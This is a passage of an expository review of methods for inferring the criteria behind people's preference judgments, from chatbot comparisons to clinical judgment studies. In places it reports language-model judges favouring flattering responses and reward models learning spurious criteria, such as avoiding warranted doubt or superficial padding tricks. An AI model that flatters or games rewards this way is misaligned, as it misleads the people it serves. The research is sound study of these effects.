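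In a harder test, the researchers added criteria found by other discovery methods. These raised the AUC for story upvotes to 0.703, well above the supposed ceiling of 0.674, and in ten of 13 tasks they added more than the bound allowed. The researchers therefore raised their ceilings to include them, and the average share left unexplained in these tasks fell from 38% to 21%. A wider search thus captured nearly half of what might have looked like taste that can't be put into words. A gap remained in 12 of the 13 tasks, though in one it was only 0.001.

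### Better annotators and executors

Using a different model to apply the criteria made less difference. Spangher and colleagues tried seven models on two tasks, and none beat their usual one, Gemma-4-31B. Combining the scores from all seven added at most 0.005 to the AUC. Rewriting the instructions to suit each model added up to 0.05 in peer review and little elsewhere. None of the seven was among the strongest models available, so a stronger model might still produce a larger gain.

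The researchers also tried several ways of combining the scores, from simple regressions to small neural networks, but none improved the predictions. Earlier, two executors using the same criteria disagreed on about a quarter of pairs, so the combining rule can change individual verdicts. But in these tasks, a more flexible rule didn't recover what the criteria had missed.

ICLR papers provide a partial check on noise, because each has several reviews. The average recommendation of half of a paper's reviewers predicted the conference's decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model, so the decisions are much more predictable than the models' scores suggest. But the comparison favors the reviewers, because their recommendations influence the decision and they read the whole paper. The models had only the abstract and basic details such as the title, so some of what they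 missed may be in the rest of the paper.

### Is the remainder beyond words?

In one experiment, a language model described each story in about 60 words without knowing how many upvotes it had received. The researchers then trained a predictor on the descriptions alone. With all 76,867 training stories, this predictor reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a predictor trained on the stories themselves and 0.665 for the written criteria. The descriptions therefore closed 77% of the gap between the criteria and the full stories. Removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made little difference in a smaller test.

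Most of what the criteria missed about these stories can evidently be put into words, but nobody has written down the rule that connects a story's description to its upvotes. A 60-word summary can mention a comic twist, and a trained model can learn which twists readers enjoy, even if nobody has a short criterion for identifying them.

Two people also examined 50 texts per task that scored high with the full model but not with the criteria. They often noticed clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea, but had trouble describing these qualities further.

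Gaps tended to be larger when more people contributed to an outcome, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues connect this to collective tacit knowledge, the standards that members of a group share and can apply but can't fully state. But outcomes decided by many people, such as citations and upvotes, also depend more on exposure and combine the tastes of people who may disagree.

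The researchers warn that a gap shows only that a trained model learned something from the outcomes that their criteria didn't convey, which doesn't prove that tacit knowledge exists. In most tasks they couldn't separate shared preferences from differences between individuals, because they lacked data on individual raters. They also trained each full model only once. No expert wrote criteria specifically for the study, and a good editor's list might capture more than the automatic search did.

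### Stuck at 66%

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* (2026) reports a limit on predicting people's choices between chatbots. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models can't replace them. In its HUMAINE study, people talk to two anonymous chatbots, compare them on four qualities, and pick an overall winner. By June 2026, 23,707 people in the UK and US had taken part, and the study had collected 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

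Prolific measured features of each conversation, including its length, structure and flattery, and had language models score its quality. A predictor using these features matched raters' choices about 66% of the time. Tuning it changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point, and embeddings alone reached only about 59%. Having a language model read both conversations and pick a winner changed accuracy by about a point, even when the model was given the rater's past reasoning.

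In another attempt, a model read the conversations along with the raters' choices and explained why each winner had won. Prolific turned these explanations into features, such as whether a chatbot cited named sources or committed to a recommendation, then had the features scored again without revealing the winner. Although the explanations had sounded convincing, adding these blind scores to the predictor lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points.

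This result is a reason to be wary of judging a criterion by how well it explains a known choice. It doesn't show that all criteria found this way are useless, because Prolific added them to a predictor that already used many features. The criteria may have measured the same things as those features, and redundant features can make a fitted predictor slightly worse. *Inverse Constitutional AI* also generates criteria from known choices, but it tests them without revealing the choices and discards the criteria that fail.

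Prolific hasn't yet asked people to repeat their judgments, so it doesn't claim that the remaining 34% is noise. It does suggest that the 66% accuracy is close to a natural ceiling, but its argument is weak. The argument is that a single factor accounts for a similar share, 65%, of the variation in people's five ratings of a comparison. But a share of variation starts at 0%, whereas guessing between two chatbots is right 50% of the time, so there is no reason for the two numbers to match.

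The report also says that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge, but that figure covers only how much people wrote in optional comments, a narrow measure. The association between demographic groups and how people weighed the four qualities was also very weak, at about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Individual habits mattered more. Someone's past votes helped predict whether they would choose a winner or declare a tie, but not which chatbot they would choose.

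### When raters score the criteria themselves

Hotel guests rate location, service and other qualities themselves, as well as the hotel overall, so there is no model to misapply the criteria. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) uses such ratings from Tripadvisor to study how people combine criteria.

Researchers often assume that an overall rating is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion, so an extra star for service always adds the same amount. Kitch and Shah assume only that a higher score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. Their method searches for the best function that meets this condition but stays close to a weighted sum when the data support one.

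The prediction error has an irreducible part, which remains even with the non-decreasing function that best fits the test ratings, and a reducible part, which is the rest. The table shows the average squared error for the 2019 reviews, in which guests rated six qualities from one to five stars.

| Method | Total error | Irreducible | Reducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.245 | 0.204 | 0.041 |
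| More flexible function | 0.217 | 0.204 | 0.013 |

The flexible method removed 69% of the reducible error but only about 12% of the total. For business, couples' and family trips, it removed 54% to 61% of the reducible error and about 8% of the total. No rule based only on the six qualities could therefore remove most of the error. In 2019 the irreducible part made up 83% of the weighted sum's error and corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.45 stars. It includes inconsistency, differences between guests, and anything outside the six qualities that affected the stay.

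A weighted sum may predict well enough and still misrepresent what people care about. Suppose a reviewer approves a project only if it is both new and feasible. Of 50 projects, 10 are both, 30 are only new and 10 are only feasible. Fitting approval = a₁ × new + a₂ × feasible gives weights of 0.14 and 0.43. The reviewer needs both qualities equally, but feasibility looks three times as important only because more of the projects are new than feasible.

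Real reviewers' overall ratings also differ from a weighted sum of their scores on each criterion. In 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026, raising one criterion by a point added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the paper's other scores were low and about 1.2 when they were high. The most flexible version of the method predicted held-out ratings best, and the weighted sum did worst.

In an earlier set of ICLR reviews, the irreducible error was 1.25 for people, 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70B, and only 0.32 for GPT-4o. Both models are single reviewers, so Llama's high error evidently reflects inconsistency within one reviewer. The gap between people and GPT-4o therefore doesn't show that human error comes mostly from reviewers weighing criteria differently.

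### Where the studies can be compared

All three studies found that more flexible ways of combining scores improved predictions only modestly or not at all. A good deal of judgment also remained unpredicted in all three, though their figures for how much can't be converted to a common scale.

| Study | Outcome | Who scores the criteria | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spangher and colleagues | Votes, decisions and awards | Programs and a language model | Share of a trained model's signal |
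| Prolific | One person's choice between chatbots | Programs and language models | Share of choices predicted |
| Kitch and Shah | One person's overall rating | The same person | Squared error |

The 85% for humour, for example, compares criteria with a trained model that makes many mistakes of its own, while the 66% for chatbots compares predictions with the choices themselves. The two figures therefore don't show that jokes are more predictable than conversations. To make them comparable, Prolific would need to fine-tune a model on whole conversations and see how far it exceeds 66%.

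Kitch and Shah's test is probably the most favourable to criteria, because the same person scored each quality and gave the overall rating. As in *LLM-Rubric*, the overall verdict may influence the specific scores, and Prolific found signs of this in its own ratings.

None of the studies asked the same people to judge the same items twice, so we don't know how much of the remainder is noise. Prolific plans to do this with its chatbot comparisons. If people matched their own earlier choices only 60% of the time, the best possible accuracy would be between 60% and 72%, and a predictor with 66% accuracy could already be close to the limit. If they matched 90% of the time, the limit would be at least 90%, and most of the 34% that the predictor gets wrong would reflect real preferences that no predictor has yet captured.

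## Does accurate prediction show that people used these criteria?

Even a constitution that predicted all of someone's choices might not describe how the person made them. A criterion can predict well because the rater followed it, or because it usually favours the same responses as whatever the rater did follow. Testing on held-out judgments won't distinguish these cases if the new pairs resemble the old ones, because the same overlap will appear in both.

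### When two criteria nearly always agree

Suppose a rater judges 100 pairs of responses, and in 96 of them the longer response is also the more detailed one. The rater cares only about detail and picks the more detailed response 80% of the time. "Prefer the more detailed response" will then correctly predict about 80 of the judgments. "Prefer the longer response" will correctly predict about 78 (80% of the 96 pairs and 20% of the other four), even though the rater doesn't care about length.

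The whole difference comes from four pairs. Even if the rater chose the more detailed response in all four, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 16. Putting both criteria into a regression doesn't help much either, because their votes have a correlation of 0.92, which makes the uncertainty about each weight roughly 2.6 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. Collecting more pairs from the same source would eventually distinguish the criteria, but only four in every 100 would help.

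Finding or writing pairs on which the criteria conflict is more efficient. In the bike-tour example, "detail" could mean towns and distances.

| Response A | Response B | "Prefer longer" | "Prefer more detailed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with towns and distances | Short, without them | A | A |
| Long, without them | Short, with them | A | B |
| Long, with them | Short, with the same ones | A | neither |
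| With them | Same length, without them | neither | A |

Most of the original data look like the top row, which can't separate the criteria. The second row shows which one matters more to a rater who cares about both, and the last two rows test length and detail separately. Even these pairs may leave other explanations open, because researchers can only separate criteria they have thought to compare. For example, a response that includes distances may also seem more expert, so a rater who values expertise would appear to value detail.

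### Many lists, similar scores

The statistician Leo Breiman named this problem the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give a court very different accounts of the same events. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, considers a regression that may use any five of 30 variables. About 140,000 sets are possible, and often many of them predict almost equally well. He illustrates this with three formulas whose errors are within 1% of one another. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, so the variables that seem to matter depend on which formula is chosen.

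The effect also occurs outside regression, even when models are scored on a separate test set. Breiman found that deleting a random 2% or 3% of the data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. As Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, modellers therefore can't determine which of the equally good models generated the data. A high score on the old kind of data can't distinguish between these models, but a new kind of data, such as the bike-tour pairs, could rule some of them out.

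Findeis and colleagues, citing Breiman, warn that quite different constitutions may perform equally well. For example, Clifford and colleagues' two PRISM constitutions have similar scores but very different criteria, although the executor's own preferences may explain part of the similarity in scores. A criterion that appears in nearly every successful list is not an accident of one run, but it could still be a stand-in for something else, because a stable correlation in the data will produce the same error in every run.

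### Formulas for clinicians' judgments

Psychologists debated this question decades before people began rating chatbots. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) studied how people combine information when they assess someone. He modelled their judgments as a weighted sum of the facts they were given and used regression to find the weights.

One participant rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each, then rated them all again several days later. The best weighted sum of the nine had a correlation of 0.948 with the ratings. The repeated ratings had a reliability of 0.876, and dividing 0.948 by the square root of 0.876 gives slightly more than 1. The weighted sum therefore predicted essentially everything about the ratings that wasn't noise. The recent studies of chatbots and creative work had no repeat test.

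Hoffman argued that even perfect prediction would not show that a researcher had discovered the mental process behind the judgments. He gave the example of someone whose judgments equal X + Y. When X + Y is positive, the formula √(X² + Y² + 2XY) gives the same answers, so the judgments can't show which calculation the person performs, if either.

This is a harder problem than separating length from detail, because no new case can distinguish the two formulas. The same can happen with written criteria. "Choose the more polite response" and "reject the less polite response" lead to the same choice in every pair, but one rater may be looking for courtesy and another for rudeness. Only other evidence, such as what the raters look at or how long they take, could show which criterion each one uses.

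Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula is correct but doesn't fully describe either mineral. He didn't think that similar incompleteness was a reason to stop building models of judgment. He thought prediction was a legitimate level of scientific description, and that a model didn't have to resemble what happens in someone's head.

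He also asked participants to divide 100 points among the pieces of information according to how much each had mattered. The participant whose ratings the formula predicted almost perfectly gave weights noticeably different from the fitted ones, while another, whose ratings were harder to predict, gave weights that closely matched them. A formula's accuracy therefore didn't show whether it agreed with the person's own account.

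One psychologist described a method for judging sociability from personality scores, in which some scores counted only when both scores in a pair were extreme. Hoffman built a formula from this description, and its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's judgments. A plain weighted sum of the scores reached 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but he stressed that this was a single case. A weighted sum can also approximate many complicated rules, so its success doesn't prove that the psychologist was simply adding up weighted scores. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) reanalysed a set of clinicians' judgments based on personality tests and found that several nonlinear models fitted better than the linear one.

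Hoffman's participants saw only a short list of facts, and all of them were in the regression, an advantage that researchers studying chatbots lack. Suppose a participant judges intelligence from school grades and ignores the father's IQ, which is also on the sheet. If the judgments correlate at 0.8 with grades, and grades correlate at 0.7 with the father's IQ, then the father's IQ will correlate at 0.56 with the judgments and look important by itself. With grades in the same regression, its weight is proportional to 0.56 − 0.8 × 0.7, which is zero.

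There is no complete list of a chatbot response's features to put in a regression. *Inverse Constitutional AI* scores each criterion separately, which is like looking only at the 0.56. Movva and colleagues control for length, but not for every other trait that might accompany a feature. Any unmeasured trait can have the same effect as the missing school grades.

### Good predictions with the wrong weights

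Even if we knew the right criteria, we still wouldn't know how much each one matters. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compared people's predictions with those of several formulas that used the same information. One formula took its weights from a model of the people's own judgments. Others used equal or random weights, but always with the right sign, so that better test scores, for example, counted in a student's favour. The table shows how the predictions correlated with the true outcomes in four of his five examples.

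| What people predicted | People | Model of the people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades (Illinois students predicting) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades (Oregon students predicting) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The weights taken from people's judgments did about as well as random weights in two rows and worse in the other two. The 0.50 for Illinois students therefore doesn't show that the model had captured their expertise in weighing information. Choosing relevant information and knowing whether it raises or lowers the prediction was enough to reach that accuracy.

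These formulas predicted outcomes such as grades, not the verdicts of the people making the predictions, so they don't directly test a constitution. But the mathematical reason they succeeded also applies to predicting verdicts. Suppose one rater gives accuracy twice as much weight as brevity, and another does the opposite. If accuracy and brevity are uncorrelated and vary equally, the two raters' scores will have a correlation of 0.80. If the differences between responses also follow bell curves, the raters will choose the same response in about 80% of pairs. If accuracy and brevity instead have a correlation of 0.5, the raters will agree in about 88%.

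A list of criteria can predict someone's choices well while ranking their priorities in the wrong order. Similarly, if a majority vote over 30 criteria predicts well, that doesn't show that raters give all 30 equal weight. The direction of a criterion (whether it counts for or against an option) usually has better support than its weight, because reversing the direction changes many more predictions. But Dawes and his colleague set the directions in advance, using what they already knew about the subject. A method that learns directions from choices can find one that fits the data but is misleading about the raters.

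### Can people say why they chose?

The best-known argument against relying on raters' own accounts of which criteria they used comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their experiments, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether position had affected their choice, virtually everyone said it had not.

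In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising related words raised the frequency of target answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered nearly all the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. Instead they said things like "I like the Tide box."

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly lead someone to make them, rather than by observing the actual causes. This can still give the right answer when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. By this account, a rater who says that a list was easier to read may well be right, because a list is noticeable and a plausible reason for the choice. A rater influenced by a response's position on the screen would probably not say so.

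The inferred criteria would also miss a preference for one side of the screen. Movva and colleagues swap the two responses at random, and the embeddings represent only text, so this preference would appear as noise in their analysis. The raters' explanations and the inferred criteria can therefore agree while both omit the same cause.

The experiments show that people's explanations can be wrong, but not how often they are wrong about chatbot responses. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argues that their own data may reflect cues about what the experimenters expected. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues wrote that Nisbett and Wilson's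 article, then nearly three decades old, was widely cited but that no experimental research programme was continuing its work.

Explanations can also be useful without accurately describing what caused a judgment. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, raters' spoken reasons helped a model predict their other choices. A reason someone makes up afterwards may still reflect what they generally value.

### Matching features to explanations

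Movva and colleagues compared their sparse features with explanations that Community Alignment raters had written. The procedure had not used these explanations to find the features. For 5,000 random pairs, a language model checked whether the rater's explanation matched any of the four features active in that pair. The explanation matched at least one in 60.4% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

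The 27-point difference is far too large to be due to chance in a sample this size. It shows that the features capture differences that people notice and consider worth mentioning. Every feature had at least 32 matches with people's explanations. This is good evidence that the features aren't just statistical artefacts with plausible names.

The match between active features and the raters' explanations is much weaker evidence about why the raters chose as they did. Active features mark differences between the two responses, and people explaining a choice usually mention a difference, whether or not it influenced them. Active features would therefore match the explanations more often than inactive ones even if the raters had invented every explanation afterwards.

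The 33.3% baseline also shows that matches are fairly easy to get, since each pair has four features that could match. If these four chances were equal and independent, each active feature would match about 21% of explanations, and each inactive one about 10%. The 60.4% therefore doesn't mean that a given feature has a 60% chance of being the rater's stated reason. The other 39.6% of cases don't show that the features are wrong either, since explanations are often brief, and Movva and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson on how unreliable they can be.

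A more demanding comparison would show the pairs to people who hadn't judged them, tell them which response had won, and ask them to explain why. If these strangers' explanations matched the active features just as often, we would learn nothing specific to the original raters from the 60.4%. Plausibility alone could produce the match, though the raters might still be right about their reasons, since a stranger can guess someone's real reason. Prolific's blind test of convincing explanations, which made its predictor slightly worse, is another reason not to rely on plausibility.

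### When a topic doesn't belong

A correct correlation can easily suggest the wrong reason for people's judgments. One feature in Community Alignment is an emphasis on sustainability and eco-friendly options, which is active in 13% of pairs. Responses with this emphasis have a win rate 34 percentage points lower, after controlling for length. Written as a criterion, the feature would be something like "prefer the response that doesn't emphasise sustainability", and a reader might conclude that the raters oppose environmentalism.

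Movva and colleagues doubt that the raters disliked green advice itself, partly because 75% of them describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. This evidence is indirect, since people with those views can still dislike green advice. Stronger evidence comes from the example conversations the researchers read, where sustainability was apparently irrelevant to what the users had asked. Someone who wants ideas for a birthday dinner may reject a paragraph about eco-friendly options because it doesn't help with the dinner.

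The model that wrote the responses was instructed to make them express different values, which could easily have led it to bring up sustainability where nobody had asked about it. The autoencoder isn't given the prompts, so it can't detect whether the user wanted sustainability discussed.

"Avoid sustainability" and "stick to the question" make the same predictions for these pairs, but their predictions would differ if a user asked how to reduce the carbon footprint of a holiday. If the raters penalize sustainability because it is irrelevant, the penalty should disappear or reverse for such prompts. If they dislike the topic itself, the penalty should remain. Movva and colleagues don't report this comparison, so although irrelevance is the better explanation, it hasn't been established.

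### Why a correlation can still matter

A criterion can affect a chatbot even if it wasn't the raters' reason for choosing an answer. Movva and colleagues point out that models can learn features that merely correlate with people's choices. A reward model trained on Community Alignment might learn to penalise sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about it. The 34-point penalty is therefore important to the developer of such a model.

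Similarly, if raters in HH-RLHF reject unhelpful answers that express doubt, a model may learn to avoid expressing doubt even when it is warranted.

An experiment on Chatbot Arena voters' dislike of refusals supports this argument. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of 1,000 of the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the modified data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Its other abilities didn't change significantly.

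Because the researchers changed the labels themselves, the result shows that the labels affected what the model learned. It doesn't explain why people voted against refusals. They may have wanted the unsafe content, enjoyed testing the chatbots, or disliked being lectured, and the reward model receives the same labels in each case.

This reply has limits even as a claim about training. The ambiguity that affects a researcher also affects a reward model. Where length and detail nearly always go together, the model might learn either one or a mixture. Findeis and colleagues say only that a model later trained on the data may learn to follow a harmful criterion that fits it. To find out whether it has, developers must test the trained model on cases where the possible criteria favor different responses. Findeis and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake, which is to assume that a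 dataset has no harmful biases because a constitution contains none. A short list is unlikely to include them all.

### Claims about data and claims about people

The argument from training supports claims about a dataset, such as "responses about sustainability usually lost" or "a model trained on these choices may learn to avoid the topic". It does not support the claim that the raters disapprove of sustainability, which would require evidence about why they rejected those responses.

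The distinction matters most when the raters belong to a demographic group, as in the PRISM experiment on regional groups. The data may show that a criterion about conciseness fits one group's 30 choices, but they don't show that people from that region value brevity, because a criterion about directness might have fitted just as well.

This ambiguity is why Findeis and colleagues warn about explaining group preferences. A claim about the group would need at least judgments from both members and non-members on pairs that differ in length and little else.

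## Which tests go beyond predicting held-out judgments?

Length and detail seldom vary separately in held-out pairs, but researchers can make a response longer without adding detail and see whether people like it better. They can also change the labels or the instructions to a judge. For example, they can plant a known rule in synthetic data and check whether a method recovers it. People's endorsement of a summary shows only that they accept it.

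### Editing one feature

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model exaggerate one feature of a response at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they had three people judge each of 100 pairs and took the majority verdict. Four reward models and three language models judged the same kinds of pairs.

In this test, people chose the version with list structure most of the time, about as often as the reward models did. Unlike a correlation, this result supports the claim that turning prose into a list made a response more likely to win for these raters and questions.

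In 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time, so "prefer technical language" might have passed as a weak criterion. Jargon's correlation with human choices was lower in the edited pairs, where jargon varied mostly by itself. People may have preferred responses with jargon in the ordinary data partly because expertise often comes with it. But different people judged different responses in the two datasets, which could also explain the lower correlation.

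The models were poor substitutes for human raters. Their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and the language models chose the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The scoring rule may inflate the 39.4% because it treats anything other than a majority for the edited response as a vote against it, even though participants could declare a tie.

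### Why a clean edit is hard

The paper's example of a length edit changes more than length. A short answer about the benefits of exercise becomes a long sentence that also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol and uses phrases such as "muscular fortification". A rater who prefers the longer answer may like its length, its detail or its technical tone.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to cancel some of these side effects. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 2.0 to a negative film review full of typos. A language model rewrites the review as positive, corrects the typos without being asked, and the score rises to 3.0. Comparing these two versions would credit the whole point to the positive tone. The researchers therefore have the model rewrite the new version as negative again. If the typos stay corrected and this third version scores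 2.8, the estimated effect of tone is only

3.0 − 2.8 = 0.2.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same procedure, so their participants compared two rewritten responses.

The correction relies on two assumptions. The side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature. Length and detail can easily violate the first assumption, because a model that adds detail will usually make the response longer, and one that removes detail will make it shorter, so the two versions still differ in length. Researchers can require the same word count, but then the model has to cut other content to fit the added detail.

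It can also be unclear what counts as a side effect. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines an ideal edit as one that changes only a single attribute and whatever it causes, and treats such edits as intractable for text. For example, adding distances to a bike-tour plan may make it seem more expert. If that impression is part of the effect of detail, removing it would make the experiment worse.

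### Predicting a choice and changing it

Edits are easier to test on reward models, which can score any number of them. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to explain a reward model's scores. Given a prompt, two responses and which response scored higher, the explainer names behaviours that the reward model seems to favour, such as breaking a process into steps. Another model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes both tests if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

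The table shows results for one reward model on 300 new pairs, with three explanations per pair. The last two rows use the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

| Explainer | Predicts original choice | Adding works | Removing works | Both work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Trained on example explanations | 73.6% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| Also trained on the results of edits | 91.6% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

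The best explainer's descriptions predicted the reward model's choice 91.6% of the time, but fewer than half passed both edits. The explainer knew which response had won, so it could pass the prediction test by naming any trait found only in that response, even one that had no effect on the score.

Passing both edits is harder but still not conclusive. A correct explanation will fail if the rewrite is clumsy. The explainer also learned from edits by a similar language model, so it may have partly learned which behaviours such models edit well. Repeating the test with people would require new raters for the edited pairs, since anyone who judged the original might remember their verdict.

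### Changing the labels

Researchers can also change the recorded choices without changing the responses, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes against refusals. The reward model's safety accuracy increased as they reversed more labels. This is evidence that the refusal feature affects training, but it isn't evidence about the voters' reasons, because the researchers changed the labels after people had voted.

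The team also recalculated the Chatbot Arena leaderboard with reversed labels, and 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. A 50-point lead means an expected win rate of 57%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. The rankings evidently depend heavily on how people vote on refusals. Whether the new ranking is better depends on whether a leaderboard should measure what voters want or what its operators consider safe.

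Experiments that change training data need a control, because almost any new data can change a reward model. For example, He and colleagues used *RewardExplainer* to find superficial tricks, such as padding, and wrote training examples that penalised them. Training on these examples raised the score of one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, from 70.2% to 78.7% on a test of resistance to such tricks. In the control, training on the same amount of ordinary preference data instead raised the score to 76.2%, so targeting the tricks accounts for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points. A similar control for the refusal experiment would be to reverse 1,000 labels found by a simple text search for refusals.

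### Does the criterion matter here?

In *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) test whether a criterion is relevant before using it to create training data. For example, "Cite primary sources" is a sensible criterion for a history question but irrelevant to a limerick. A language model writes requests to which the criterion might apply, and several models produce 20 answers to each request. One judge then scores every answer from 1 to 10 on how well it meets the criterion, and another scores its overall quality on the same scale without seeing the criterion.

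The first check is whether the criterion matters for a request. It compares the blind judge's scores for answers that meet the criterion (those scoring above 7 for compliance) and answers that don't (below 7):

d = difference between the two average scores / pooled standard deviation.

Suppose four answers that meet the criterion get blind scores of 7, 8, 8 and 9, and four that don't get 6, 7, 7 and 8. The averages differ by 1 and the standard deviation within each group is 0.82, so d is 1.22. The researchers keep requests with d between 0.5 and 2. A lower value suggests that the criterion makes little difference to quality or that other variation hides its effect. A higher value suggests that the difference is too obvious to be useful for training, or that the scores hardly vary within each group.

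The second check is whether the criterion explains the difference between two particular answers. If they differ by ΔA in compliance and ΔB in overall quality, then

attribution ratio = ΔA / max(ΔA, ΔB).

The difference in compliance must be at least 0.6 times the difference in quality. The researchers discard a pair that differs by 2 points in compliance and 5 in quality, a ratio of 0.4, because something other than compliance probably explains much of the difference in quality.

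A high ratio does not establish that the criterion explains the difference in quality. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for several ways to say "thank you for your help", and the criterion favours varied alternatives. The two answers score 9 and 5 for compliance, and 10 and 9 for quality, which gives a ratio of 1. But the better answer is also about twice as long. The ratio would still be 1 if the blind judge had awarded the extra point for length, because the formula compares the sizes of the gaps in compliance and quality without testing whether they have the same cause.

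The check on requests has a similar weakness. Stronger models may meet more criteria and also write better answers, so the two can correlate even if meeting the criteria doesn't improve the answers. Both judges are also DeepSeek-V3.2 with different prompts, so they may share biases.

The resulting data improved a chatbot. Qwen3-8B scored 35.0% on IFBench, a test of instruction following, after training on 20,000 selected pairs, compared with 32.3% after training on 35,000 pairs judged by people. The table shows the results when Wang and colleagues removed the checks one after another, with a separate set of pairs for law.

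| Training pairs | IFBench | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 41.3 |
| Random | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Full method | 35.0 | 47.9 |
| No ranking by attribution ratio | 33.0 | 47.0 |
| No attribution ratio at all | 31.3 | 46.7 |
| Neither check | 28.7 | 46.2 |

In law, the method did 12.8 points better than random pairs without either check, and the checks added only 1.7 more. Most of the benefit therefore came from the other selection steps, which include choosing an answer that meets the criterion over one that doesn't. The checks made a larger difference on IFBench, but each score comes from a single training run. The scores are also consistent with a 300-question test, where a two-point difference would be only six questions.

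These checks don't show that people use the criteria, because no human raters took part. Repeating the first check with human raters instead of the blind judge would test whether a criterion matters to people when they judge a particular kind of request.

### Giving guidance to a judge

*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guidance inferred from human choices makes a language model better at judging code. In the dataset, people compared two programs and chose A, B or a tie. The researchers used about a fifth of the examples to write the guidance and the remaining 3,785 to test it. Accuracy rose from 60.4% for the default judge to 66.3% for the full system.

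To write the guidance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for recurring differences between people's choices and the default judge's, such as qualities that the judge tended to overlook. It also read reasons for the human choices that a language model had guessed from the recorded votes. In the full system, a model also writes criteria for each new task, such as how closely a web page should match the request, and compares the two programs on each criterion.

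| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Default judge | 60.4% | 64.4% |
| Judge with task-specific criteria | 62.2% | 66.3% |

By this comparison, the guidance adds about four points and the task-specific criteria add about two. The guidance's effect in the bottom row may be slightly smaller, because the 62.2% may come from a version without a filter that discards any verdict that changes when the programs swap places. Adding that filter at another stage added one point.

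Adding criteria did not always improve accuracy. When the judge scored each program separately against its criteria instead of comparing the two directly, accuracy fell to 55.0%. Adding an empty space for guidance on each task category made little difference (64.9%, compared with 64.6% without it), so the text of the guidance seems to matter.

Some of the improvement may come from general knowledge about good code rather than from the raters' votes. Kimi-VL-A3B, a weaker judge, improved from 46.5% to 56.9% with guidance it had written itself and to 60.7% with guidance from Claude, but Gemma-4-31B did slightly better with its own guidance. Writing guidance from randomly shuffled votes would show how much of the gain depends on what these raters chose. If the gain disappeared, that would show only that the original guidance contains useful information about the choices, which it could do by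 describing something that merely correlates with the raters' real reasons.

### Does an explanation help someone predict?

Researchers who study explanations use a related test called simulatability. An observer predicts a system's decisions with and without an explanation, and the improvement measures how informative the explanation is. Comparing an executor that has a constitution with a default judge follows the same logic. The observer is a language model, and it predicts the raters' decisions.

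*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the observer reads the explanation of a decision and predicts that decision. In counterfactual simulation, the observer predicts what the system will do when the input changes. An explanation can pass the forward test by simply stating the answer, as in "A is better because it uses a list."

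Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this. They first checked whether the observer could predict the decision from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. If so, they counted the explanation as leaking the answer. They then calculated the improvement separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and gave the two groups equal weight:

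adjusted score = (improvement with leaking + improvement with non-leaking) / 2.

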